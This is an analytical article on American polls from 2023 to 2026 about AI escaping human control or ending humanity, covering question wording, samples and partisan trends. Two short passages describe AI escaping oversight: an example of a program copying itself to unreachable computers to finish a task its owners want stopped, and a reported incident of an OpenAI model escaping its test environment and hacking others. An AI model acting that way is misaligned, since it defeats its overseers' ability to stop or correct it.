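# What Americans expect about AI escaping human control: the polls since 2023

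## Who polls Americans about AI, and what the questions measure

Since the spring of 2023, pollsters have asked Americans whether artificial intelligence could escape human control or end the human race, how likely that is, and how soon it might happen. The questions followed a March 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI systems. The subject was new to most respondents then, but by October 2026 the Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) described it as science fiction that had become a pressing concern.

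Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways that humans can no longer stop or correct. For instance, a program might copy itself onto computers its owners cannot reach and continue a task they want to end. Extinction is a related but different outcome. Humanity could lose control of AI and survive, and people could use a perfectly obedient AI to kill on a vast scale, say by having it design a virus. Pollsters still ask about extinction more often, probably because people who have never thought about AI can understand "the end of the human race" without an explanation. But when someone says they are worried about extinction, pollsters can't tell how that person thinks AI would cause it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When interviewers asked which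 concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, programs that act on their own.

Pollsters who do ask about control tend to ask what the government should do about it. In an AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported on, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A person can want that and still think loss of control is very unlikely, much as people favor fire regulations without expecting their own house to burn.

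Pew Research Center uses "control" to mean people's personal control over how AI is used in their lives, rather than human control over AI systems. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) found that 57% of adults felt they had little or no such control, and that 61% wanted more. A job applicant who cannot opt out of screening software lacks this kind of control, even though the employer can switch the software off at any time.

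### The pollsters and their samples

Pew is a nonpartisan research organization funded mainly by its parent, the Pew Charitable Trusts. It picks home addresses at random from a Postal Service list and invites one adult at each to join a standing panel. This produces a probability-based sample, in which nearly every adult had some chance of selection. Quinnipiac University in Connecticut runs its own poll and gets a probability-based sample by telephone. For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March release that shares its title with a later one, live interviewers called randomly generated landline and cell phone numbers. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC draw respondents from AmeriSpeak, NORC's randomly recruited panel, according to AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026).

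YouGov, a UK-based polling and market research firm, surveys people who volunteer for its opt-in panel. Because the panel is not a random sample, YouGov draws a random sample of people from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and looks for panel members who resemble them. For an earlier survey on AI, documented in GovAI's *Appendix A*, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and narrowed them to 2,000 by matching on gender, age, race and education.

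Rethink Priorities is a non-profit think tank. No candidate or party committee funds it, according to *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023). It recruits through Prolific, an online pool of study participants, and does more than most pollsters to correct the sample. It fits a statistical model of how answers vary with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, predicts the answers for each combination of those traits, and weights the predictions by each combination's share of the population. Its percentages are therefore estimates for all adults rather than tallies of participants' answers.

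The AI Policy Institute, which aims to inform lawmakers and the press, polls likely voters rather than all adults. It writes its own questions and buys access to opt-in web panels. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) cites a check on this method, in which the institute paid YouGov in 2023 to repeat some of its questions word for word and got similar results. But YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the check could not detect an error that opt-in panels share.

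All these pollsters adjust their samples, most of them by weighting. If people under 30 make up 15% of a sample but 20% of the population, the pollster counts each of their answers as one and a third. The margin of error is how far chance alone would usually move a figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people, it is at most about 98/√*n* percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level, which means 19 polls in 20 would land within that distance of the result from asking everybody. Weighting widens the margin because some answers count for more than others. Quinnipiac's 1,397 interviews are about as precise as 880 from a simple random sample.

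| Poll | Sample | People | Stated margin (points) | Simple formula (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues, June 2025 | Probability-based | 5,023 | ±1.6 | ±1.4 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Probability-based | 1,397 | ±3.3 | ±2.6 |
| AP-NORC, July 2026 | Probability-based | 1,165 | ±3.7 | ±2.9 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Opt-in | 1,007 | ±4.2 | ±3.1 |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Opt-in | 1,000 | about ±3 | ±3.1 |

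For the opt-in polls, the margin of error is only a rough guide because the formula assumes a random sample. Weighting also cannot correct for a difference that the pollster has not measured. It is not obvious whether online samples overstate or understate concern about AI. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them, so an online panel with too many AI users would overstate concern. But Rethink Priorities found that infrequent internet users tended to be more concerned about AI, and that weighting by internet use hardly changed its estimates.

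Probability-based samples also have a weakness, because most people decline to take part. The response rate, accounting for refusals and dropouts at every stage since recruitment, was 3% for Pew's survey and 7.4% for AP-NORC's.

### Five kinds of question

A worry question measures how concerned people are about an outcome, not how likely they think it is. YouGov, for example, asked, "How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI will ..."

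Likelihood questions ask people to choose words that describe how likely an outcome is. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50 years, on a scale whose lowest answer was "not at all likely". People may interpret such words differently, so that "moderately likely" means a 10% chance to one person and a 50% chance to another. To reduce this ambiguity, Rethink Priorities asked respondents in June 2023 to estimate, as a percentage, the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. But many people are not used to thinking in numerical probabilities. Rethink Priorities cautioned that respondents may not understand what different percentages imply, and that the question's wording and answer options could easily influence them.

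Other questions present a statement for people to agree or disagree with. The best-known statement, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, is that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of adults agreed and 26% disagreed. Such questions can overstate support, because some people agree with almost any statement that sounds reasonable. A statement can also combine two claims. The AI Policy Institute reported in June 2026 that 84% of likely voters agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure it is dealt with. A voter who accepted the risk but distrusted Congress could not express both views. This question is one of the few that mention loss of control by name, but it doesn't measure how many people expect it to happen.

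Pew asked the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. Kennedy and colleagues sorted the replies and put 17% of them, or about one in ten of all adults, under people's ability to control AI. That was behind the erosion of human skills and connections (27%) and just behind damage to accurate information (18%). The replies about control were themselves mixed. Pew illustrated them with a man's concern that society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI", which is as much about lawmakers as about AI. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 8.8% of people who rejected the extinction statement gave as a reason that AI would stay under our control.

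Open questions measure salience, or how readily an issue comes to mind unprompted, and they give much lower figures. The Existential Risk Observatory, another non-profit, asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. According to Rethink Priorities, only about 7% of its American respondents mentioned AI. Nearly half of Americans had told YouGov they were concerned about AI causing human extinction. The two results are compatible because YouGov's question mentioned that possibility.

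### How YouGov tested its wording in April 2023

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults on April 3 how concerned they were about AI ending humanity. In total, 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat), while 23% were not very concerned, 17% were not at all concerned, and 13% were unsure. The margin of error was under one point, but a large sample doesn't correct for a leading questionnaire. Respondents had just answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another about the proposed pause. The pause question quoted the open letter's fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". The question about concern also assumed that AI could end humanity.

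After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a follow-up poll of 1,000 adult citizens from April 7 to 11. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to the end. It first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, over several time spans, and then about nine possible causes, including AI. Respondents rated how likely each cause was, and only those who did not answer "impossible" were then asked how concerned they were. One in ten called extinction by AI impossible. Of the whole sample, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, for the same 46% total as in the earlier poll.

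So the original figure does not seem to have depended on the pause question or on the lack of an "impossible" option. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because YouGov changed several things at once and two effects could have cancelled out. For example, listing eight other catastrophes might make AI seem less threatening, while asking several questions about the end of the world might make people more pessimistic.

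The follow-up also found that only 43% were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, three points fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. YouGov concluded that naming a cause makes people likelier to say they are concerned, and called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than the broader event that contains it. The gap for AI could be chance, but the gap for nuclear weapons, which concerned 66%, is too large for that. The label fits only loosely, because the fallacy is about probability and YouGov asked about concern. People may be more troubled by a vivid cause than by an abstract ending without misjudging the odds of either.

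YouGov ran a cleaner test on the pause question, giving each respondent one of three wordings at random. When the question asked only whether people would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, 57% supported it. The original wording, which mentioned the technology leaders and their fears, drew 61%. A version that added the critics' reply, that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research, drew 60%. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, "at least for the wording tested". But with roughly 330 people per version, each figure has a margin of error of more than five points, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Support under the original wording had fallen eight points from 69% on April 3, when the letter was fresh news, which is a larger change than any difference between the versions. Rethink Priorities found 51% support with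 a question that mentioned only "some" technology leaders, gave the opposing view and offered a neutral answer.

People who tell pollsters they are "very concerned" may mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that the thought of it makes them anxious. Jamie Elsey and David Moss of Rethink Priorities pointed out this ambiguity on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many members work on risks from AI. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million could honestly give that answer in the second sense. Elsey and Moss therefore asked separately about likelihood and about how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. They estimated that 28% worried a fair amount or more. That figure covers every kind of harm from AI, so it isn't a corrected version of YouGov's 46%, but it does suggest that much of the concern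 YouGov recorded is not a daily worry.

YouGov's follow-up asked about likelihood as well as concern. For AI, 44% called extinction at least somewhat likely and 46% were concerned. For an act of God, 62% thought it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned. People's concern evidently doesn't depend only on how likely they think extinction is, and the close match for AI may be a coincidence.

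The ambiguity of "concerned" matters less when the same pollster repeats the question. Long-run, comparable polling on AI is rare, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out, but YouGov has repeated its question about worry. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A change in how people understand "concerned" would probably have affected both groups, which suggests that liberals did become more worried.

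## How many Americans worry that AI will end humanity, and who they are

In the spring of 2026, 45% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. The share was almost the same three years earlier, then fell ten points before recovering.

| Interviews | Very or somewhat concerned | Change since previous reading (points) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 (two polls) | 46% | |
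| November 2023 | 43% | −3 |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | −7 |
| March 2025 | 37% | +1 |
| June 2025 | 43% | +6 |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | +2 |

YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the question for the November 2023 figure. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* provides the next figure and summarizes the YouGov survey of 1,110 adults it came from. YouGov (2025) published both 2025 figures, and YouGov (2026) published the latest, from interviews with 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2.

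Some of these changes could be due to chance. The March and June 2025 polls each had a margin of error of about four points, which makes the margin on the change between them √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points. This is less than the eight points from adding the two margins, because two polls are seldom both far off in opposite directions. The rise from 37% to 43% only just exceeds 5.7 points, and because YouGov rounds its percentages, the unrounded change could be anywhere from five to seven points.

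The longer recovery is easier to trust. Concern rose nine points between late 2024 and spring 2026, more than the margin of error of about five and a half points. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative also rose, from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025 and 46% in spring 2026. In each survey, the same people answered both questions, so an unusually pessimistic sample in June 2025 could have raised both figures, but YouGov is less likely to have drawn a second such sample the following spring.

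The series is not perfectly consistent. Some polls cover all adults and others only citizens, and the questions asked before this one have varied. On April 3, 2023, it was the last of three questions. In spring 2026 it came at the end of a long questionnaire about AI, after questions on deepfakes, job losses, machine consciousness and whether AI should make decisions about deadly force. Those questions may have raised concern a little. If so, the underlying level of concern in 2026 could be somewhat lower than in 2023.

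Between February 18 and March 1, 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. This question does not belong in the series with the similar ones about AI, because respondents could have had nuclear weapons or engineered viruses in mind. Logically, the broader possibility should worry people at least as much as AI alone, yet the figure is four points below the one for AI a month later. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it fits YouGov's 2023 finding that people worry more when a question names a specific cause.

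In spring 2026, YouGov found that 18% of Americans were very concerned about AI ending humanity, a smaller share than for any of the 15 other harms it listed. For example, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes and 57% about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making". The oversight item is the closest of these to loss of control, but it would also cover an employer who lets software reject job applicants without checking its decisions.

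### The polls of autumn 2026

All the poll results in the table predate a burst of public warnings in September 2026. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a researcher quit the AI developer Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. The *New York Times* reported on the essay on September 12, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea.

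Two polls were certainly conducted after the warnings. Public First, a London pollster, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on September 13–15, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes the other, a September 18–21 survey for the *Economist*. Quinnipiac very probably conducted its interviews after the warnings too, since it released its results on September 30 and introduced them by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". The CBS News and AP-NORC interviews probably also came afterwards, since CBS News published its poll on September 18 and the Associated Press reported the AP-NORC poll on October 8.

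A Quinnipiac University poll found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The total of 73% is 28 points above YouGov's spring figure, but the two polls are not directly comparable. Quinnipiac's question was broader, because AI can threaten human survival without ending the human race, so more people could say they were concerned. In YouGov's online survey, 18% also chose "not sure", whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's telephone respondents gave no answer. Excluding the undecided, concern is 54% in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's, which narrows the gap to 20 points. Some of that gap may be a real increase after the warnings, but the change of wording makes it impossible to tell how much.

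Quinnipiac did repeat one broader question, and 53% of adults said they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. So the warnings do not seem to have made people more negative about AI in general, though someone could easily become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily life.

Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose which concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity while 33% chose autonomous agents doing so. A person who is very worried about both, but slightly more about human misuse, counts only toward the 52%, so the share of Americans who worry about autonomous AI is probably much higher than 33%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. That question is closer to loss of control than YouGov's,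 but it still covers harms that humans could stop and put right.

About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll rated human control of AI as a highly important government priority. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about as many gave that rating to protecting workers. Only about half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, so respondents were not calling everything important. The similar ratings for human control and protecting workers suggest that many people see control as one of several sensible goals rather than as an emergency.

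### Party and ideology

In 2023, worry about AI ending humanity varied little with people's politics. Conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals in YouGov's data, and the AI Policy Institute found a similarly small difference between Republicans and Democrats. By September 2026, people on the left were clearly more worried on several measures.

| Interviews | Question | Left | Right |
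|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% |
| 2023 | AI Policy Institute: AI could threaten human existence | Democrats 75% | Republicans 78% |
| February–March 2026 | YouGov: concerned about "a technology" ending humanity | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% |
| March–April 2026 | YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity | Democrats 52% | Republicans 48% |
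| September 13–15, 2026 | Public First: at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% |
| September 18–21, 2026 | YouGov: risks from AI are very serious | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% |
| Published September 2026 | YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% |

The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be explained by sampling error. If each poll included about 300 liberals, the margin of error on the change would be roughly ten points. The timing of the rise is less clear. The four-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in spring 2026 could easily have been chance, so the divide may have opened over the summer. Liberals could also have been much more worried than conservatives by the spring without the party figures showing it, because many Democrats call themselves moderates and may have worried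 less than liberal Democrats.

The size of the gap also depends on the question. It is widest, at 24 points, on whether AI's risks are "very serious", a question that covers jobs, privacy and much else. It is ten points on Public First's question about the destruction of humanity. Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call that outcome "almost certain", as Landymore notes, and the parties differ mainly in how many people see a moderate risk.

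Other research found no political divide in concern about AI generally. Pew has asked since 2021 whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025, when it included about half of each party. Travis M., writing for Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, studied worries about 16 AI issues, including misinformation and scams. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, although conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination.

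These results are compatible with YouGov's because they concern AI in general and opinion has since changed. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) tracks confidence in AI to act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had such confidence. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Pew's tie in mid-2025 would fit a crossover between those dates. Much of the partisan shift therefore came before the September warnings.

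### Why liberals became more worried

One possible reason is that liberals find warnings from AI executives more believable than conservatives do. For Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), focus group members turned a dial to show how they reacted to a message as they heard it. Engagious ran separate tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In late July, participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

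For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect and made risks that had sounded like conjecture seem real. If that is right, conservatives want a different kind of evidence that AI is dangerous, and are not especially resistant to the idea.

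I would not put much weight on this, however, as an explanation of the national trend.<br>

Focus groups are small, Engagious does not name the client who paid for the work, and the messaging's goal, according to the document, is to build support for "safety guardrails." The second script also differed from the first in other ways, such as acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction and replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. Any of these changes could have helped.

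The explanation also doesn't fit 2023, when technology leaders were issuing stark warnings too but liberals were no more worried than conservatives. Either liberals have become more receptive since, or something else has changed. General trust in the executives is unlikely to be the reason, because 74% of adults told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But people can distrust a company and still believe its warnings about its own product. About half of Public First's respondents thought the executives' warnings were sincere, while 26% called them marketing.

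Another possibility is that people are following their party's leaders. The Express Tribune reports that President Trump has made AI development an economic priority and dismissed the warnings about human survival. This fits the swap in confidence that Rutgers found. But if Republicans were simply following Trump, conservatives' worry should have fallen, and it barely moved, from 45% to 44%. Trump's influence could plausibly have offset a rise in worry, but this is hard to check.

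Liberals may also have become more worried about extinction because they turned against AI for other reasons. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 59% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans were very concerned about AI replacing jobs, a much wider gap than the one on extinction. Democrats were also more likely to expect AI to have negative effects on society, by 51% to 41%. The timing fits this explanation reasonably well, but none of these surveys tested it. A pollster could do so by showing the executives' warnings, or Trump's response to them, to randomly chosen respondents and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

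### Age, sex, education and use of AI

Age made the biggest difference in April 2023. YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people 65 and older. This was partly because younger people were more worried about human extinction from any cause (62% against 29%). They were also more likely to think it could happen within a decade. But they were no more worried than older people about nuclear weapons or world war.

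By spring 2026 the age gap had disappeared.

| Group, March–April 2026 | Concerned | Not concerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| 30–44 | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| 45–64 | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| 65 and older | 44% | 41% | 15% |
| Men | 45% | 40% | 16% |
| Women | 46% | 35% | 20% |
| No college degree | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| College degree | 43% | 48% | 10% |

With 282 respondents under 30 and 209 aged 65 or older, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 11 points. There could still be a modest gap, but not one of 30 points. The national figure has held steady while concern has fallen substantially among the young and risen substantially among the old.

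Whether younger people worry more about AI in other ways depends on the question. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 expressed more concern than those 60 and older. But when YouGov asked people in spring 2026 to pick words describing how they felt about advances in AI, 53% of the oldest group chose "concerned", compared with 39% of the youngest.

Men and women were about equally concerned about extinction. This is surprising because, in the same survey, 39% of men but only 23% of women expected AI's effects on society to be positive, and women were more likely to say they felt scared. Graduates were nearly as concerned as other people, but far fewer of them were unsure and many more were unconcerned. Total concern varied little by race, but 14% of white respondents were very concerned, compared with 25% of Black and 27% of Hispanic respondents.

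People who use AI often or know a lot about it have been about as worried as other Americans, or more so. In April 2023, frequent users were much more concerned about extinction than people who never used AI. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. Age may explain some of this, since young people were then the most worried and may also have used AI the most. More recent evidence suggests little difference. Rutgers found in August 2026 that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, close to the 50% of all adults. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending humanity, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned, compared with 41% of all adults.

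## How likely Americans think it is, and how soon

In October 2025, 63% of American adults told Yahoo/YouGov (2025) that AI was likely, "at some point in the future", to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. The 1,770 respondents rated the likelihood of five predictions about AI, including this one. Few pollsters have asked so directly how likely loss of control is.

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely | Total unlikely |
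|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% | 36% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 38% | 63% | 37% |
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% | 39% |
| AI will help solve problems like curing cancer | 15% | 45% | 60% | 40% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% | 47% |

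The share of people who expected loss of control was ten percentage points higher than the share who expected destruction. So at least one adult in ten thinks humans will probably lose control of AI but survive.

Two of the other majority views are harder to reconcile. 63% of adults called it likely that AI would become uncontrollable, and 61% called it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% must have called both likely, because the shares add up to 124%. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 38% (0.63 × 0.61).

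Someone could hold both views without contradiction. An AI system running as thousands of fast copies might escape control without being smarter than a person. Someone might also call anything above a 40% chance "somewhat likely", including two outcomes that can't both happen. But in Yahoo/YouGov's prediction, people lose control because AI becomes "so intellectually advanced", and I doubt that a quarter of Americans were thinking about fast copies of a human-level system.

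More probably, many people had no settled view and found each prediction plausible as they read it. Between 53% and 64% called each of the five predictions likely, although some are hopeful and others are dire. YouGov also left out a "not sure" option, which 13% had chosen on the previous question, about whether AI's effect on humanity would be positive or negative. On that question, only 47% expected a mostly negative effect. So at least about 6% of adults called the destruction of humanity likely without expecting AI's effect to be mostly negative, which makes little sense as a considered forecast.

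The "very likely" answers are probably a better guide to what people firmly expect. More people called loss of control very likely (25%) than any other outcome, and they could be entirely different people from the 22% who thought it very likely that AI would never surpass us.

### Why other polls found anything from 27% to 86%

Other pollsters have asked about catastrophe or extinction rather than control. The AI Policy Institute got the highest figure in 2023, when 86% of voters said AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event and 76% said it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Because both questions asked what AI "could" do, a voter who put the chance at 1% could agree with both. A catastrophic event could also fall far short of extinction.

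The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the 2023 open letter, asked adults how likely advanced AI was to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Two-thirds put the chance at 61% or higher. The pollster, Bryson Gillette, reached 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel between September 29 and October 5 (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Because the question assumes there are no proper safeguards, these answers can be much higher than people's overall estimates of the risk. For example, someone who thinks the chance of serious harm is 70% without safeguards and 10% with them, and that safeguards are as likely as not, has an overall estimate of 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. That person counts toward the two-thirds but thinks AI will probably not cause such harm.

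The lowest figure comes from the online magazine The Argument, which surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In that survey, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Interviews | Poll | Outcome | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI Policy Institute, voters | Accidental catastrophe | AI could cause it | 86% |
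| April 2023 | YouGov, adult citizens | Human extinction | At least somewhat likely | 44% |
| September–October 2025 | Future of Life Institute, adults | Significant harm, if no safeguards | 61% chance or more | About 67% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov, adults | Destruction of humanity | At least somewhat likely | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | Jain, registered voters | Human extinction | Likely | 27% |
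| September 2026 | Public First for Politico, adults | Destruction of humanity | At least a moderate risk | 63% |

The gap between The Argument's 27% and Yahoo/YouGov's 53% is the most puzzling, because both asked whether an outcome was likely. Who was polled can't explain much of the gap. Registered voters make up roughly two-thirds of adults, so even if every unregistered adult expected extinction, the figure for all adults would only just pass half. Expectations probably didn't halve in eight months either, since worry about extinction barely changed in YouGov's polls between June 2025 and the following spring.

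The remaining explanation is how the questions were asked. "Destroy humanity" is vaguer than "go extinct", and some people may have taken it to mean the collapse of society. The lack of a "not sure" option probably also raised Yahoo/YouGov's figure, since people with no opinion had to choose an answer.

Public First asked adults how large the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune reports that 17% called this outcome "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, but only the 17% clearly said that they expected AI to destroy humanity, since people can see a risk of something without expecting it to happen.

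The share of people choosing the strongest answer varies much less between polls than the totals do. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 17% called extinction from AI "very likely", and in October 2025, 20% said the same about the destruction of humanity. Public First's 17% chose "almost certain", a stronger answer than "very likely", so more people may have become convinced by September 2026. It may also be that about a sixth of people pick the most alarming answer whatever its label.

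### Putting a number on extinction

In April 2023, Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction. They estimated that 9% of the public thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely".

These figures are far below the 44% that YouGov found the same month. YouGov set no time limit, and Elsey and Moss suggested that some of its respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. The answer scales also differed. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" as a step below "moderately likely", and some people who chose that answer might have told YouGov that extinction was "somewhat likely".

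Elsey and Moss also considered whether people were hiding their real views for fear of seeming unhinged if they predicted extinction, or naive if they dismissed it. People may be more candid about what others think, so respondents also guessed what share of the public considered extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, somewhat above the 9% who held that view themselves. The gap could reflect slight underreporting, or people may overestimate how many others expect extinction. Elsey and Moss could not tell which.

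In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans to estimate the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. Based on answers from 2,407 adults, it estimated that the public's mean answer would be 26%, the median 15%, and the most common about 1%, with 13% of people answering exactly zero.

A few high answers can pull the mean well above what most people think. Suppose five people answer 1%, 1%, 15%, 40% and 73%. Their mean is 26%, their median 15% and their most common answer 1%. These figures are similar to the public's, but none of the five gave an answer close to 26%. Rethink Priorities therefore advised against summarizing such estimates with a single number and recommended showing the whole distribution.

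The answer format also seems to matter a lot. In April, Rethink Priorities estimated that 66% of adults considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, only 13% put the chance at zero. The June question covered a longer period, which could explain some of the difference, but many people evidently use "not at all likely" to mean a small chance.

Rethink Priorities proposed that future surveys ask about a range of threats, which would make the estimates easier to interpret. If people also gave an asteroid a 15% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100, their 15% for AI would reflect how they use percentages more than what they think about AI.

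In the same June survey, 59% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. A second version of the question asked whether people supported the statement, and 58% did while 22% opposed it. The AI Policy Institute found 70% agreement among voters in 2023. These results are consistent with the low probability estimates, because even a 1% chance of extinction is enough to justify making prevention a priority.

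Few of those who disagreed said it was because they were confident humans would stay in control. In Rethink Priorities' follow-up study, 8.8% gave that reason, which amounts to only about 2% of the public. However, people answered in their own words, and more of them might have agreed with the reason if Rethink Priorities had suggested it.

### When people expect it

Pollsters have asked more about when AI will match or surpass humans than about when it might escape human control. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 49% of adults expected expert-level AI within two years, and 49% expected superhuman AI within five years, or by the autumn of 2030.

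Yet within a month, 61% told Yahoo/YouGov that AI would probably never surpass human intelligence. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss asked the reverse, how likely AI was to eventually become more intelligent than people, and 67% said at least moderately likely, while only 15% said "not at all likely". Opinion may have shifted between 2023 and 2025, but the two surveys from autumn 2025 are too close together for a shift to explain why they differ. People seem to lean toward whichever possibility the question mentions, and asking when superhuman AI will arrive implies that it will, so I would treat the 2030 date as very rough.

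Rethink Priorities found that 9% of respondents considered extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The difference doesn't mean that people expect the yearly risk to grow. Someone who thought it was a constant 1% would put the chance at about 10% over 10 years and 39% over 50, and could reasonably choose a stronger word for the longer period.

YouGov's April 2023 polls add little about timing, because the questions with time spans covered the end of humanity from any cause. YouGov notes that it asked how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence, not when it would.

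None of these questions covers when humans might lose control of AI. Yahoo/YouGov's "at some point in the future" could mean next year or the next century. The dates for superhuman AI don't show this either, because people may expect humans to keep control of superhuman systems for decades, or to lose control of less capable ones sooner.

### How AI ranks against other threats and issues

AI looks much less prominent as a threat when people have to compare it with others. In YouGov's April 2023 follow-up, people rated AI a more likely cause of extinction than an alien invasion or infertility, but less likely than an asteroid impact, and nuclear weapons ranked highest. When Elsey and Moss asked for the single most likely cause that month, they estimated that 42% of adults would choose nuclear war and only 4% AI. AI ranked last of the five specific threats they listed, behind even a pandemic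 (8%).

By August 2025, AI may have moved up a little. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to select up to three likely causes of human extinction.

| Cause | Selected by |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% |
| Global warming or climate change | 34% |
| A pandemic | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% |
| Robots or artificial intelligence | 16% |
| A volcano or tsunami | 15% |

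Most of the rise from 4% to 16% is due to people now being able to make three choices instead of one. AI received about 8% of all choices, still twice its 2023 share, but that may be because AI is more popular as a second or third choice than as a first.

Two months later, 53% told Yahoo/YouGov that AI would probably destroy humanity. A person can believe that and still think nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are more likely to do so, but that would be a very bleak outlook for so many people to hold. This is another reason to doubt that all of the 53% really expect what they told the pollster.

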